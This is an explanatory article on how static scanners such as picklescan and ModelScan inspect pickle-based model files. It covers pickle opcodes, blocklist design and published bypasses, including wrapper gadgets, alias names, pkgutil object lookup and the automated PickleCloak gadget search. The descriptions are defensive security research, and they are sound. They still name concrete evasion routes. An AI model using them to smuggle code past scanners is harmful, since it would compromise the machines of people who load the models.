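# Static scanning of AI model files and the techniques that evade it

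## How loading a model file can run code

Static scanning of AI model files means checking a saved machine learning model for harmful instructions without loading or running it. Training a large model is expensive, so developers often download finished ones from a model hub, a public site for sharing models. *PickleFuzzer* (Applegate and Kellas, 2026) puts the number of models on Hugging Face, the largest hub, at 2.7 million in April 2026. Many model files are small programs as well as stores of numbers, and loading the file runs the program. Scanners such as the open-source tools picklescan and ModelScan try to identify dangerous files before anyone loads them.

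A neural network consists mostly of weights, the numbers that training adjusts, arranged in arrays called tensors. Loading the weights alone would only require copying numbers into memory. But a program that uses the model must also match each tensor to its layer, and it sometimes needs the layer objects themselves, with their settings and custom types. Python's built-in pickle format can save nearly any kind of object. A pickle file stores instructions for rebuilding the object, and Python carries them out when it loads the file.

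The manual for Python's *pickle* module warns that the module "is not secure" and that a crafted file can execute arbitrary code. It also explains that pickle files store functions and classes by name only. When the loader reaches a name, it imports the corresponding module and fetches the function or class from the user's own Python installation. An attacker therefore doesn't need to include a harmful function's code in the file. The pickle can name a standard library function that runs shell commands or deletes files, and supply its arguments.

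The names get into the file when someone saves the object. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) explains that a class can define a method, `__reduce__`, that returns a function and some arguments. Pickle writes both into the file. When loading the file, Python calls the function with those arguments and keeps the result as the rebuilt object. This lets a tensor class, for example, reread its weights from disk, but nothing restricts which function the method may return.

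### The pickle machine, step by step

A pickle is a sequence of instructions, called opcodes, that a small interpreter inside Python, the pickle machine, carries out. Pickle has no official specification, and the closest substitute is the long comments in the source of Python's pickletools module. According to those comments, the machine has no loops, tests or arithmetic, and it executes each opcode once, in order, until it reaches STOP. Opcodes add and remove objects at the top of a stack. The machine also keeps a memo, a numbered store for objects that the pickle will need again. The object on top of the stack at STOP is the result.

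The table shows how the machine loads a harmless object from a stream in version 2 of the pickle format. The object is an OrderedDict, Python's dictionary type that remembers the order of its entries, and it holds two settings, `layers` = 2 and `width` = 64. The table omits the opcodes that copy objects into the memo because they do not change the stack.

| Opcode | What the machine does | Stack afterwards (top at the right) |
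|---|---|---|
| PROTO 2 | Reads the format version | (empty) |
| GLOBAL `collections OrderedDict` | Imports the module `collections` and pushes its OrderedDict class | OrderedDict class |
| EMPTY_TUPLE | Pushes an empty list of arguments | OrderedDict class, `()` |
| REDUCE | Removes both, calls the class with no arguments, pushes the result | empty OrderedDict |
| MARK | Pushes a marker | empty OrderedDict, mark |
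| BINUNICODE `layers` | Pushes a string | empty OrderedDict, mark, `layers` |
| BININT1 2 | Pushes a number | empty OrderedDict, mark, `layers`, 2 |
| BINUNICODE `width` | Pushes a string | empty OrderedDict, mark, `layers`, 2, `width` |
| BININT1 64 | Pushes a number | empty OrderedDict, mark, `layers`, 2, `width`, 64 |
| SETITEMS | Removes everything down to the mark and stores it as key–value pairs | OrderedDict with `layers` = 2, `width` = 64 |
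| STOP | Removes the top object and returns it | (empty) |

Most of these steps only move data around, but GLOBAL imports the object named by two strings in the file, and REDUCE calls what has been imported. Python's standard machine does not check whether the callable (the function or class that REDUCE calls) builds an object. If the file had named a function that passes its argument to the operating system's shell, the same REDUCE opcode would have run a command and put the function's return value on the stack in place of the dictionary. The stream could then rebuild a working model, so that the user notices nothing.

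Early versions of Python did check at this point that the callable was marked as safe for unpickling. The developers removed the check in Python 2.3, released in 2003. Comments in the copy of Python hosted by Android describe the change as giving up "any pretense that it might be safe" to load pickles from untrusted parties. Nobody had done a security analysis thorough enough to guarantee safety, and the developers saw no use that would justify the effort.

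### Opcodes that import, call and alter

Qin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DITTO*, a paper that introduces a scanner of that name, sort the security-sensitive opcodes by their effect.

| Effect | Opcodes | How they work |
|---|---|---|
| Import | GLOBAL, STACK_GLOBAL, EXT1, EXT2, EXT4 | Fetch a class, function or other object. GLOBAL reads the name directly from the stream, STACK_GLOBAL takes it from the stack, and the EXT opcodes look up a number in a registry that Python keeps |
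| Call | REDUCE, INST, OBJ, NEWOBJ, NEWOBJ_EX, BUILD | REDUCE calls any callable with the arguments on the stack. INST, OBJ and the NEWOBJ pair create an instance of a class. BUILD restores an object's saved state, and calls the object's own `__setstate__` method if there is one |
| Alter | APPEND, APPENDS, SETITEM, SETITEMS, ADDITEMS | Add entries to an existing list, dictionary or set |

These categories overlap a little. INST both imports and calls its class, and BUILD on an object without a `__setstate__` method overwrites the object's attributes, which is closer to altering than to calling.

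SETITEMS only filled a new dictionary in the example above, but it is among the sensitive opcodes because it can also change objects outside the model. An import opcode can put an object on the stack that existed before loading began, such as a table that the running Python process relies on, and SETITEMS can then add entries to it. For Qin and colleagues, the typical attack is therefore an import followed by a call or an alteration. An import alone can also run code, because Python runs a module's top-level code the first time it imports the module.

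### How a PyTorch file wraps a pickle

Few models travel as bare pickles. PyTorch, the framework that most model developers use, has since version 1.6 put the pickle inside an uncompressed ZIP archive. PyTorch's *Serialization semantics* (2026) gives the layout:

```
checkpoint.pth
├── data.pkl      (the pickle)
├── byteorder     ("little" or "big")
├── data/
│   ├── 0         (raw numbers)
│   ├── 1
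│   └── …
└── version
```

Nearly all the bytes are under `data/`, where each entry holds one block of raw numbers. The file `data.pkl` holds everything else about the saved object. PyTorch's developers recommend saving a model's "state dict", an OrderedDict that maps each parameter's name to its tensor, so a typical `data.pkl` contains a larger version of the stream in the table. PyTorch saves with version 2 of the pickle format by default, so imports in these files usually appear as GLOBAL.

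Loading ordinary weights also involves importing and calling functions. *03 LOADING TORCH MODEL DETAILS*, a byte-by-byte walk through a checkpoint of the language model Llama, shows the machine pushing the name `tok_embeddings.weight` and then reaching a GLOBAL opcode for the module `torch._utils`, which contains the function that reassembles a tensor from its raw numbers. A scanner that flagged every file containing an import would flag practically every PyTorch model, so it has to judge which imports are acceptable.

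The loader, here `torch.load`, checks whether the file begins as a ZIP archive, opens it, finds `data.pkl` and passes it to the pickle machine. This sequence of unpacking and decoding steps, called the loading path, differs between frameworks. *The Art of Hide and Seek* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2025) notes that Keras and NVIDIA's NeMo toolkit also pack their models into archives, while Joblib, an older Python library for saving objects, accepts several kinds of compression. A scanner has to follow the same path before it can read any opcodes. Since PyTorch 2.6, `torch.load` also defaults to a restricted mode, `weights_only`, which refuses imports outside a fixed list that includes OrderedDict.

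Some other formats hold only data. SafeTensors, which Hugging Face released in 2022, encodes weights and no instructions, and Qin and colleagues also classify GGUF, a format for running language models, as data-only. Other formats are harder to classify. Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025) found in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* that Keras and Skops save models as JSON, a plain data format, but process it in a way that makes it behave like code. TensorFlow's developers call their SavedModel format insecure for untrusted models.

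### The threat model

The attacker in this literature is a stranger with an account on a model hub. Liu and colleagues assume that this person can upload models like anyone else but has no access to the victim's computer. The victim downloads the model and loads it in the course of normal work, perhaps to fine-tune it or try it out. The payload, the harmful action in the file, runs during loading, before the victim has given the model any input. It runs with the same rights as the victim's own programs, so it can read any files and credentials the victim can read and reach whatever the victim's machine can reach over the network.

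Qin and colleagues also assume that the user's machine and the framework are sound before the file is loaded, and that the user knows which loading function the file requires. Both assumptions narrow the problem to the file. They also leave out a different danger, weights deliberately trained to make the model misbehave. Such a model can be stored in a format that holds only data, and reading opcodes would not reveal the danger.

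*From .pth to p0wned*, by the security company Rapid7, describes a Hugging Face account that had uploaded several malicious PyTorch files. When loaded, the files downloaded and started a remote access trojan, a program that lets an outsider control the machine. Kellas and colleagues report that almost all the malicious models found on Hugging Face use pickle.

### Why pickle persists

Pickle spread because it is convenient. Trail of Bits' *Never a dill moment* (2021) notes that it comes with Python, requires no extra software, handles custom objects and lets people pause training and resume it later. PyTorch made it the official way to save models in 2018, according to Liu and colleagues, and much of the industry followed.

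Pickle's share among new models is now fairly small. Qin and colleagues examined 10,023 Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, each with more than 1,000 downloads a month, and found pickle-based models in 929 of them, or 9.3%. Those repositories held 9,544 such files, some from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM, and the most popular had 7.2 million monthly downloads. The count looks solid because the researchers did not rely on file extensions alone, which do not prove that a file contains a pickle. They accepted a valid result from Hugging Face's own pickle scan as proof and checked the remaining 1,266 candidates separately. Of these, 685 needed pickle, 580 did not, and one was inaccessible.

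In March 2025 Kellas and colleagues surveyed 16,661 repositories of any age with at least 1,000 monthly downloads and found that 44.9% contained pickle models. The two studies count different populations, so the gap between 44.9% and 9.3% doesn't measure how fast pickle is declining, though it does suggest that people publishing new models mostly choose other formats. The old files are still in use. Repositories containing pickle had 2.1 billion downloads a month in the 2025 survey, up from about 500 million two years earlier. Most of those downloads were from repositories that also offered a SafeTensors copy, so many need not have involved the pickle file. But repositories with pickle models and no SafeTensors or other alternative still accounted for more than 400 million downloads a month. Conversion between formats can fail, and maintainers who do convert often keep the pickle file to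 support older software.

### Reading a file without running it

Dynamic scanning finds out what a pickle would do by loading or running the model in isolation and observing what happens, while static scanning reads the opcodes without executing them. Applegate and Kellas distinguish Python's built-in deserializers, which parse and execute the opcodes, from its disassembler, pickletools, which only parses them. Picklescan and ModelScan both rely on pickletools.

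A dynamic scanner has to run a payload to observe its behaviour. ModelTracer, a research tool of this type, loads the file and then analyses a trace of the execution. Qin and colleagues left it out of their comparison of scanners because they considered loading the file first unsafe on a user's own machine. Isolation reduces the risk but requires more infrastructure, and a payload can be written to stay inactive when it detects a test environment.

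Static scanning takes little compute and doesn't run the file's code, which suits a hub with millions of files. However, the scanner has to predict what the file will do when loaded. Part of this is easier because the pickle machine has no branches or loops, so opcodes run in the order they appear in the file. But the file contains only the names of the functions it imports, not their code. To pass `collections OrderedDict`, a scanner needs prior information that this callable is harmless, and it needs the same information about any function in any library the user has installed.

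## How blocklist scanners read a pickle file

A blocklist avoids much of that work because it lists only names known to be dangerous, but a scanner that relies on one lets every other name pass. Picklescan and ModelScan both rely mainly on blocklists. *ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, 2026) describes the procedure common to static scanners, which disassemble the pickle, collect its imports and compare them with lists their developers prepared.

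ModelScan resembles picklescan because it grew out of the older tool. Matthieu Maitre wrote picklescan. Its page on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, is titled *Security scanner detecting Python Pickle files performing suspicious actions* and has a reading list that runs from a talk at the 2011 Black Hat security conference to several 2022 pieces on the dangers of pickled models. Protect AI, which sells security products for machine learning, later built ModelScan, and writes in its documentation, *ModelScan*, that picklescan "heavily inspired" the tool. Maitre has since carried a picklescan change over into ModelScan 0.8.1, according to Safety, a company that tracks changes in Python packages.

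### From file to report

Both scanners go through the same steps.

1. The scanner works out what kind of file it has. Picklescan recognises PyTorch files from before the ZIP layout by a "magic number", a fixed value that PyTorch stores near the start. An advisory in GitLab's database concerns a flaw in this check, which version 1.0.3 fixed.
2. If the file is an archive, the scanner opens it and finds the pickle inside.
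3. Python's pickletools module turns the bytes of the pickle into a list of opcodes and their arguments.
4. The scanner goes through this list and notes the module and name of everything the pickle imports.
5. It looks up each pair of module and name in its lists.
6. It prints what it found and returns an exit code, a number that other programs can act on.

ModelScan's documentation more loosely describes the scanner as reading the file "one byte at a time just like a string" to look for unsafe code signatures. In a pickle file, though, the text `eval` in a model's vocabulary does not trigger an alert, because it is only data unless an opcode imports something by that name.

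None of the six steps checks what the file does with an import. The scanner does not record the arguments passed to an imported function, or whether a REDUCE opcode ever calls it. A file that imports a blocked function and never uses it therefore gets the same report as a file that uses it to run a command.

### Why STACK_GLOBAL is harder than GLOBAL

Step 4 is easy for the GLOBAL opcode because it has both strings attached. Pickletools returns them together, as in `collections OrderedDict`, and the scanner splits the text at the space. INST also has both strings attached, and picklescan has handled it since version 0.0.12, according to the changelog in Safety's *Picklescan*.

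The STACK_GLOBAL opcode, which arrived with version 4 of the pickle format, takes the module name and the object name from the stack instead. A scanner that only lists opcodes has no stack, so it must work out which earlier strings would be on top when STACK_GLOBAL runs.

Picklescan and ModelScan take a shortcut to find STACK_GLOBAL's two arguments, instead of simulating every opcode's effect on the stack, which would be the reliable method. Both tools contain a function called `_list_globals`. According to OSV's *GHSA-9gvj-pp9x-gcfr*, an entry in a public database of software flaws, the function searches back through the opcodes before STACK_GLOBAL for the arguments and raises an error if it cannot find both. The entry concerns a mistake in how far back the function searched. Both tools had the mistake, and picklescan fixed it in version 0.0.27, in August 2025.

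The memo complicates the search. Python avoids writing the same string twice, so when a file imports a second class from `collections`, it may refer to the module's name by its number in the memo instead of repeating it. The scanner must therefore track what the file has stored under each number. Picklescan added support for the PUT opcodes, which store values in the memo, in version 0.0.10.

The shortcut works for files written by Python's own pickler, because it puts the two strings, or references to them, directly before STACK_GLOBAL. Someone who writes a pickle by hand can arrange the opcodes differently.

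### The OrderedDict example

When the scanner reads the dictionary from the previous section (`layers` = 2, `width` = 64) in version 2 of the format, it records nothing at PROTO. At GLOBAL it records the pair `collections`, `OrderedDict`. The remaining opcodes, including REDUCE and SETITEMS, import nothing, so it passes over them until it reaches STOP.

Version 4 rebuilds the same dictionary from a slightly different stream.

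| Opcode | What the scanner does |
|---|---|
| PROTO 4, FRAME | Records nothing |
| SHORT_BINUNICODE `collections` | Keeps the string in its list of opcodes |
| MEMOIZE | Notes that memo entry 0 is `collections` |
| SHORT_BINUNICODE `OrderedDict` | Keeps the string in its list of opcodes |
| MEMOIZE | Notes that memo entry 1 is `OrderedDict` |
| STACK_GLOBAL | Looks back past the MEMOIZE opcodes, finds `OrderedDict` and then `collections`, and records the pair |
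| EMPTY_TUPLE, REDUCE and everything up to STOP | Records no further import |

Both streams produce a list with one import. Neither scanner reports a problem, because picklescan lists `collections OrderedDict` as safe and ModelScan does not list it as dangerous. ModelScan has no record that OrderedDict is safe.

The sample report on picklescan's PyPI page is for a demonstration model whose pickle imports `eval`, the built-in Python function that runs text as code. Picklescan prints the location of the pickle inside the archive, the line "global import '\_\_builtin\_\_ eval' FOUND", and a count of one infected file. The module was called `__builtin__` in Python 2 and is called `builtins` in Python 3, but Python 3 still writes the old name when saving in version 2 of the pickle format, which is PyTorch's default. A blocklist therefore needs entries under both names.

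### Lists and verdicts

Picklescan's lists are two Python dictionaries in its source code, `_unsafe_globals` and `_safe_globals`. Each entry pairs a module with either specific names or an asterisk, which stands for everything in the module. A fragment in OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1790* shows both kinds. The entry for `pip`, Python's package installer, has an asterisk, so any import from `pip` counts as dangerous. The entry for `profile`, a module for timing programs, lists only `Profile.run` and `Profile.runctx`.

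Corgea's *Picklescan is Vulnerable to Unsafe Globals Check Bypass through Subclass Imports* reports that picklescan compared module names exactly up to version 0.0.30. The blocklist marked the `asyncio` package with an asterisk, but that entry did not match imports from modules inside the package, so picklescan labeled them only as suspicious. The proposed fix was to apply a package's entry to the modules inside it as well.

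Picklescan checks each import in a pickle file against two lists. It labels imports in `_safe_globals` safe, those in `_unsafe_globals` dangerous, and all others suspicious. Averlon's *GHSA-g38g-8gr9-h9xp*, an early 2026 advisory on version 1.0.3, notes that picklescan does not count suspicious imports as issues. A company that runs the scanner automatically and checks only the exit code will therefore treat a file with suspicious imports but no dangerous ones as clean. Suspicious imports do appear in the full list of imports, so anyone measuring picklescan's accuracy has to decide whether to count them as alarms.

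Liu and colleagues argue that the middle category reduces neither false positives nor false negatives. It leaves the decision to users, who often lack the security expertise to make it.

ModelScan has no such category. It grades its findings as critical, high, medium or low, and an import missing from its blocklist produces no finding. Cloudsmith's *Securing LLM dependencies against serialisation attacks* gives examples of the grades: `os.system`, which runs a shell command, is critical, and `webbrowser`, which can open a web page, is high. A Lambda layer in a Keras model, which can contain arbitrary Python code, is medium. The grades rank how much damage a function could do, not how likely the file is to be malicious. All four grades lead to the same exit code.

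| | picklescan | ModelScan |
|---|---|---|
| Latest version | 1.0.4 (as of June 2026) | 0.8.8 (as of May 2026) |
| Formats | Pickle, PyTorch's ZIP archives, NumPy arrays | Pickle and its variants (PyTorch, Joblib, dill, cloudpickle), Keras, TensorFlow SavedModel |
| Lists | Blocklist and allowlist | Blocklist, graded by severity |
| Import on the blocklist | Dangerous | Critical, high, medium or low |
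| Import on no list | Suspicious, not counted as an issue | No finding |
| Exit codes | 0 nothing found, 1 malware found, 2 scan failed | 0 nothing found, 1 issue found, 2 scan failed, 3 no supported file, 4 wrong usage |

ModelScan's exit code 3 is useful because it distinguishes a file the scanner could not read from one it has checked. The tool can also list the files it skipped.

The blocklist in picklescan 1.0.3, released in February 2026, had about 60 entries, according to Averlon's advisory. An entry may block a single function or a whole package, so this count is a poor measure of how many functions the list covers. ModelScan's documentation gives no count for its blocklist.

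### Why the designers chose blocklists

Blocklist scanners are fast because looking up a name in a list takes almost no time, and they don't need the libraries that the file refers to. Qin and colleagues ran the scanners on a laptop over 1,051 models, the largest of them 31.7 GB. ModelScan took an average of 0.16 seconds per model and picklescan 0.21 seconds. The researchers' own scanner, which passes the suspicious parts of each file to a language model, took 4.2 seconds.

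A blocklist also doesn't flag libraries its developers have never heard of. Liu and colleagues consider a uniform allowlist, which rejects everything not known to be safe, impractical for a general scanner. Every framework needs its own functions to rebuild its models and keeps adding more. An outdated allowlist flags harmless models, while an outdated blocklist passes harmful ones. The second failure is easier to tolerate for a tool that has to win users, because they notice false alarms immediately but may not notice a missed harmful model for a long time.

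Liu and colleagues note that native Python has only a few functions that are dangerous in themselves, such as `eval` and `exec`. This made a blocklist look feasible, but a great many library functions call these few internally, so blocking only the originals leaves other ways to reach them.

### The getattr dilemma

Even a complete blocklist would have to handle functions that are dangerous in some files and harmless in others. The standard example is `getattr`, a built-in Python function that takes an object and a string and returns the object's attribute with that name.

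Ordinary models often use `getattr`. Python writes a call to it into the pickle when a saved object refers to one of its own methods, so a developer can publish a file containing the call without having written it. Qin and colleagues examined a file of YOLO11, Ultralytics's object-detection model, and found that it used `getattr` to retrieve the `forward` method of the part of the network that makes the detections. Another harmless model used it to look up fixed settings, such as the type of learning schedule used in training.

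The same flexibility makes `getattr` useful to an attacker. The scanner compares imports with its list, so it ignores the name that `getattr` looks up, which is an ordinary string. If the blocklist omitted `getattr`, an attacker could get around many of its other entries by importing an object that isn't blocked and using `getattr` to fetch a blocked function from it.

Picklescan and ModelScan both block `getattr`, which leads them to flag harmless models. Qin and colleagues read the opcodes of 21 popular files that Hugging Face had labelled "unsafe" and found nothing malicious. Most were fine-tuned YOLO models that used `getattr` in the ordinary way. Both scanners flagged every one. The user sees only a notice that the file contains a "dangerous import", followed by the name `getattr`. The notice omits the object and the string passed to `getattr`, which someone would need to judge the case.

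Moving `getattr` to picklescan's suspicious category would stop these alarms, but automated users would then let the attacks through as well. No list of names can separate the YOLO file from the attack, because both use `getattr`. Stricter lists involve the same tradeoff. Trail of Bits' *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) describes an allowlist that the company built for Fickling, its competing scanner, from the imports in 3,000 popular pickle files. The criteria for a safe import exclude anything that gets or sets attributes.

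### Upkeep and stated limits

Picklescan depends heavily on one person. DepScope's *picklescan*, a page of package statistics from March 2026, lists a single maintainer and 40 versions. Releases have been frequent recently, and piwheels' *picklescan* shows 20 between 26 February 2025 and 2 March 2026, including two on the same day. Protect AI maintains the open-source ModelScan and sells a commercial scanner, Guardian, which it recommends to customers who need more comprehensive protection. The two open-source projects have not behaved much like rivals. A 2024 copy of picklescan's documentation at Socket, a software security company, referred users to ModelScan for "more generic model scanning".

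Under the instructions in picklescan's code repository, developers must update both lists when a bug report or security advisory reveals a gap. To add an entry, a developer creates a sample pickle that calls the missing function, writes a test that expects the verdict "dangerous", and confirms that the test fails. The developer then extends the blocklist and runs the test again. The test makes a closed gap unlikely to reopen unnoticed. However, an entry of this kind normally appears only after somebody has found and reported the function, and users remain exposed until they install the new version.

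Picklescan's maintainers don't claim that a clean result means a file is safe. Their documentation defines exit code 0 as "scan did not find malware", a convention taken from the antivirus program ClamAV. Protect AI notes in its documentation that developers sometimes put code into a model for convenience. It advises users to ask the model's author about any finding and decide for themselves whether the code is acceptable. It also recommends scanning a model before first use, after training and before deployment, since someone could tamper with the stored file in between. Repeated scans can help detect such tampering if the harmful function is on the blocklist.

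## Dangerous functions missing from the blocklist

Each entry on a blocklist covers one name or one package, but Python and its libraries offer many other ways to get the same effect. Liu and colleagues call these alternatives gadgets, meaning ordinary library functions that an attacker can use to do something dangerous. NumPy, Python's main library for numerical arrays, has one in the part that connects Fortran code to Python. According to GitLab's *GHSA-r8g5-cgf2-4m4m* (2025), a malicious pickle could use this function to run arbitrary code, and picklescan did not detect it until version 0.0.33.

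Liu and colleagues distinguish attack gadgets, which do the damage, from helper gadgets. An attack gadget must be missing from the scanner's blocklist, outside code must be able to call it, and it must pass arguments that the attacker controls to a risky function such as `eval`. A helper gadget does the same thing as `getattr`, which every scanner in their study blocked. Attackers need helpers because many attack gadgets are methods of a class, and reaching a method can require looking it up by name.

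Most published gaps have one of three causes: a library function wraps a dangerous one, a blocked function has a second name, or a function does a kind of harm that the list's developers did not consider.

### Functions that wrap a dangerous one

Some library functions are meant to run code. A debugger, for example, has to run the program being debugged. *Free Hugs*, a series of posts by the software security company Checkmarx, describes an early case of such a function missing from a blocklist. Picklescan listed `exec` but not `bdb`, a debugger module in Python's standard library that has a method that works like `exec`.

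The researchers' first attempt still triggered an alert because it used `getattr`, which is on the blocklist. PyTorch saves models in version 2 of the pickle format by default, and that version refers to methods through `getattr`. Version 4 can name the method directly, which removes the blocked call from the file. Picklescan then labelled the import suspicious rather than dangerous, and the model passed the scan on Hugging Face. ModelScan had the same gap.

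Picklescan's maintainer quickly added `bdb`, a related debugger and a module for file operations to the blocklist, and ModelScan's developers copied the additions. Checkmarx then found another wrapper in `asyncio`, the standard library's package for concurrent programs, and the maintainer added it too. The researchers also built a payload around a PyTorch function to show that even a list covering the whole standard library would leave gaps.

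### The same function under another name

A blocklist matches functions by name, but one Python function can have several names. An example in Liu and colleagues' paper calls `os.system`, yet the resulting pickle contains the name `posix system`, because on Linux the `posix` module defines the function. On Windows the `nt` module defines it, so a blocklist needs entries for the function under all three module names.

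These names are predictable, but Kellas and colleagues demonstrated a harder case in an appendix to their paper. When a Python module imports `os` for its own use, other programs can reach `os` through that module. They wrote a pickle that called `os.system` through a PyTorch module that imports `os`. ModelScan blocks `os.system` under its usual name, but it passed this file because the import appeared to belong to PyTorch. To recognise the function, a scanner would have to analyse the libraries as well as the pickle to find what each module imports.

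Picklescan's blocklist entry for the `profile` module covered `Profile.run` but not the module-level function `run`, which executes code in the same way. GitLab's *GHSA-7wx9-6375-f5wh* (2026) reports that version 1.0.3 found no issues in a file that used `profile.run`. Snyk's *picklescan@1.0.3 vulnerabilities* lists version 1.0.4 as the fix.

The vulnerability CVE-2025-10157 was in picklescan's rule for matching module names. Picklescan compared the names exactly, so its blocklist entry for `asyncio` missed modules inside the package, such as `asyncio.unix_events`. OSV's *CVE-2025-71364* records that version 0.0.30 closed this gap for one function in that module. JFrog's *XRAY-720930* (2025) reports that version 0.0.31 fixed the general fault, which David Cohen of the software company JFrog discovered, and rates its severity 9.3 out of 10.

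Correcting the rule was more effective than adding the single function to the blocklist, because it also covered functions that nobody had reported. Few gaps can be fixed this way. The method works when a dangerous function is in a package that the list already blocks, but not when the function is reachable through PyTorch.

### Functions that do a different kind of harm

An attacker can do harm by overwriting a file, without running a command during loading, because the user or the operating system may later run or rely on that file. In their other demonstration, Kellas and colleagues wrote to a file of their choice through a standard library module that ModelScan did not list, instead of using Python's built-in file functions. ModelTracer, a dynamic scanner that monitors the model file as it loads, also missed the attack because it does not classify writing a file as malicious. The researchers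 reported both bypasses to the scanners' developers.

Picklescan also failed to block a file-writing function from Python's old packaging tools before version 0.0.33, according to releasealert.dev, a site that collects security notices. An attacker could have used the function to overwrite critical system files.

Trevor Madge of the security company Sonatype discovered that picklescan's blocklist did not include `pip`, Python's package installer, according to the company's *CVE-2025-1716*. A model file could call `pip` to fetch a package from the internet, and the package's installation script would then run the attacker's code. The pickle itself would contain only a call to a tool that most Python users have and trust. Picklescan 0.0.21 blocked everything in `pip`, and version 0.0.22 added more names to the blocklist.

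Trail of Bits confirmed in September 2025 that attackers could exploit such gaps on Hugging Face as well. The company uploaded a malicious pickle to a test repository, and no scanner there flagged it. The pickle's payload could replace the model with an attacker-controlled one from the internet. The company did not disclose which import it had used.

### An automated search for gadgets

Researchers found most of these cases one at a time. Liu and colleagues automated the search with a tool called PickleCloak, which they presented at the USENIX Security conference in August 2026. They ran it on the standard library of Python 3.10.14 and on three widely used packages, NumPy, SymPy and Pandas. Installing PyTorch also installs NumPy and SymPy, so an attacker can count on finding them.

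PickleCloak starts with every function whose source code contains a call to a risky function. Most of these are useless to an attacker, who also needs to control what the risky function receives. The tool therefore traces how data moves through each function:

1. For an assignment, it draws an arrow from every variable on the right-hand side to the variable on the left.
2. For a call, it draws an arrow from every variable in the arguments to the function that receives them. If a method changes its own object, as a list's `append` does, the arrow goes to the object.
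3. It keeps the function only if arrows lead from the function's own parameters to the critical argument of a risky call.

Suppose a function removes the spaces from its parameter `text`, stores the result as `cleaned` and calls `eval(cleaned)`. PickleCloak keeps this function because the arrows lead from `text` to `cleaned` to `eval`. If the function always called `eval` on the same fixed string, no arrow would connect the parameter to `eval`, and PickleCloak would discard the function.

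| Source | Functions with a risky call | Left after data-flow analysis | Working gadgets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard library | 660 | 229 | 78 |
| NumPy 2.2.4 | 521 | 148 | 34 |
| SymPy 1.13.3 | 293 | 40 | 15 |
| Pandas 2.2.3 | 331 | 30 | 8 |
| Total | 1,805 | 447 | 133 |

The last column adds up to 135 because the paper counts some gadgets under two kinds of harm. In one place, the paper gives the starting number for Pandas as 311, which would make the first total 1,785. With either total, the analysis removed about three quarters of the candidates.

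The researchers checked a random sample of 150 functions that PickleCloak had kept, and in all of them the data could reach the risky call. Among 150 discarded functions, they found eight (5.3%) that looked exploitable. At that rate, the roughly 1,350 discarded functions would include about 70 more possible gadgets. PickleCloak examines one function at a time, so it misses cases where one method stores a value in an object and another method uses it.

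PickleCloak then gave a language model, DeepSeek-V3, the source code of each remaining candidate function and the path the data took, and prompted it to write a working exploit. It checked each attempt for obviously forbidden functions, ran it to see whether the intended effect occurred, and returned any error message to the model for another try. Of the 108 exploits that passed these automatic tests, the researchers confirmed 104 by hand. These used 100 attack gadgets and four helpers. Where an exploit relied on `getattr`, the tool substituted a helper gadget, and all 100 attacks still worked.

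The researchers recovered another 16 gadgets from the model's failed attempts. They found 13 more by considering risky functions that their original search left out. Of the final 133 gadgets, more than half could run arbitrary code. Most of the others could read or write files, and a few could reach the network.

### How the scanners performed

Liu and colleagues saved each of the 133 gadgets in a plain pickle file, which all four scanners could read, so any miss was due to a scanner's rules, not trouble unpacking the file. They tested picklescan 0.0.26, ModelScan 0.8.5 and two online services, Hugging Face's version of picklescan and Protect AI's commercial scanner. The first three missed nearly all the gadgets. Protect AI's scanner did best but still missed 89%, or about 118.

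These rates suggest that the blocklists held few functions beyond those already reported. They do not measure how well the scanners detect ordinary malware, because the gadgets were new to the scanners' developers. Protect AI upgraded its online scanner after receiving the findings, and its bug bounty programme paid the researchers $12,000 in total.

### What patching achieved

Picklescan's developers fixed a long series of gaps in 2025 and 2026.

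| Fixed in version | What picklescan had missed |
|---|---|
| 0.0.21 | The package installer `pip` |
| 0.0.30 | One function in a module inside `asyncio` |
| 0.0.31 | Every module inside a blocked package, because of exact name matching |
| 0.0.33 | The NumPy helper, the file-writing function, and unlisted functions in two modules that the list covered only in part |
| 1.0.4 | The plain `run` function in `profile`, at least seven standard library modules that can run code or commands, and a function that looks up any object by name |

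The last of these was the most serious. GitLab's *GHSA-vvpj-8cmc-gx39* (2026) describes a function in the standard library's `pkgutil` module that returns whatever object a piece of text names. An attacker could use it to obtain any blocked function without importing that function in the pickle. The scanner inspected only the import of the harmless-looking lookup function, so leaving it off the blocklist let attackers bypass every other entry. OSV's *CVE-2026-3490* rates the vulnerability 10.0, the maximum severity.

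*mmaitre314 picklescan Vulnerabilities*, a page that tracks the tool's security record, counts 58 CVE entries since 2025, including some for flaws other than functions missing from the blocklist. Competitors also look for these gaps. Chhabria writes in *Open-Sourcing ModelAudit* that the makers of that rival scanner filed seven advisories against existing scanners, including one for a universal bypass with a severity of 10.0. A high count therefore partly reflects how closely people have examined picklescan.

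None of the 58 entries is in the US government's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities. This is only weak evidence that attackers ignore the gaps, since a victim whose scanner reported nothing may never learn how the attack got through. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) reports malicious models on Hugging Face that picklescan and ModelScan had missed, partly because the scanners' blocklists omitted functions that open network connections.

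Ali and Case also retested newer scanner versions while evaluating their own dynamic scanner, ModelShield. They used 15 calls from Liu and colleagues' work. Five of these use obviously dangerous functions such as `eval`, which any blocklist should contain, so the other ten are a better measure of progress.

| Scanner | Plainly dangerous (of 5) | Standard library gadgets (of 4) | NumPy, SymPy and Pandas gadgets (of 6) | Total (of 15) |
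|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan 0.8.8 | 5 | 0 | 2 | 7 |
| picklescan 1.0.4 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 11 |
| ModelAudit 0.2.45 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 14 |
| Fickling 0.1.11 | 5 | 4 | 6 | 15 |

Picklescan caught all four standard library gadgets but only two of the six from other packages. ModelScan caught none of the standard library gadgets, although the research describing them was already public. ModelAudit missed only one gadget, in a file on which it hung. Fickling caught all ten, but this is less impressive because it also flagged all 252 harmless files in another part of the study.

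Ten gadgets are a small sample, and the researchers did not choose them at random, so the result cannot show what share of the 133 each scanner now catches. It does fit the advisories, which show that Picklescan's developers have mostly closed the gaps reported to them, while ModelScan's developers have been slower.

### Prospects for a complete list

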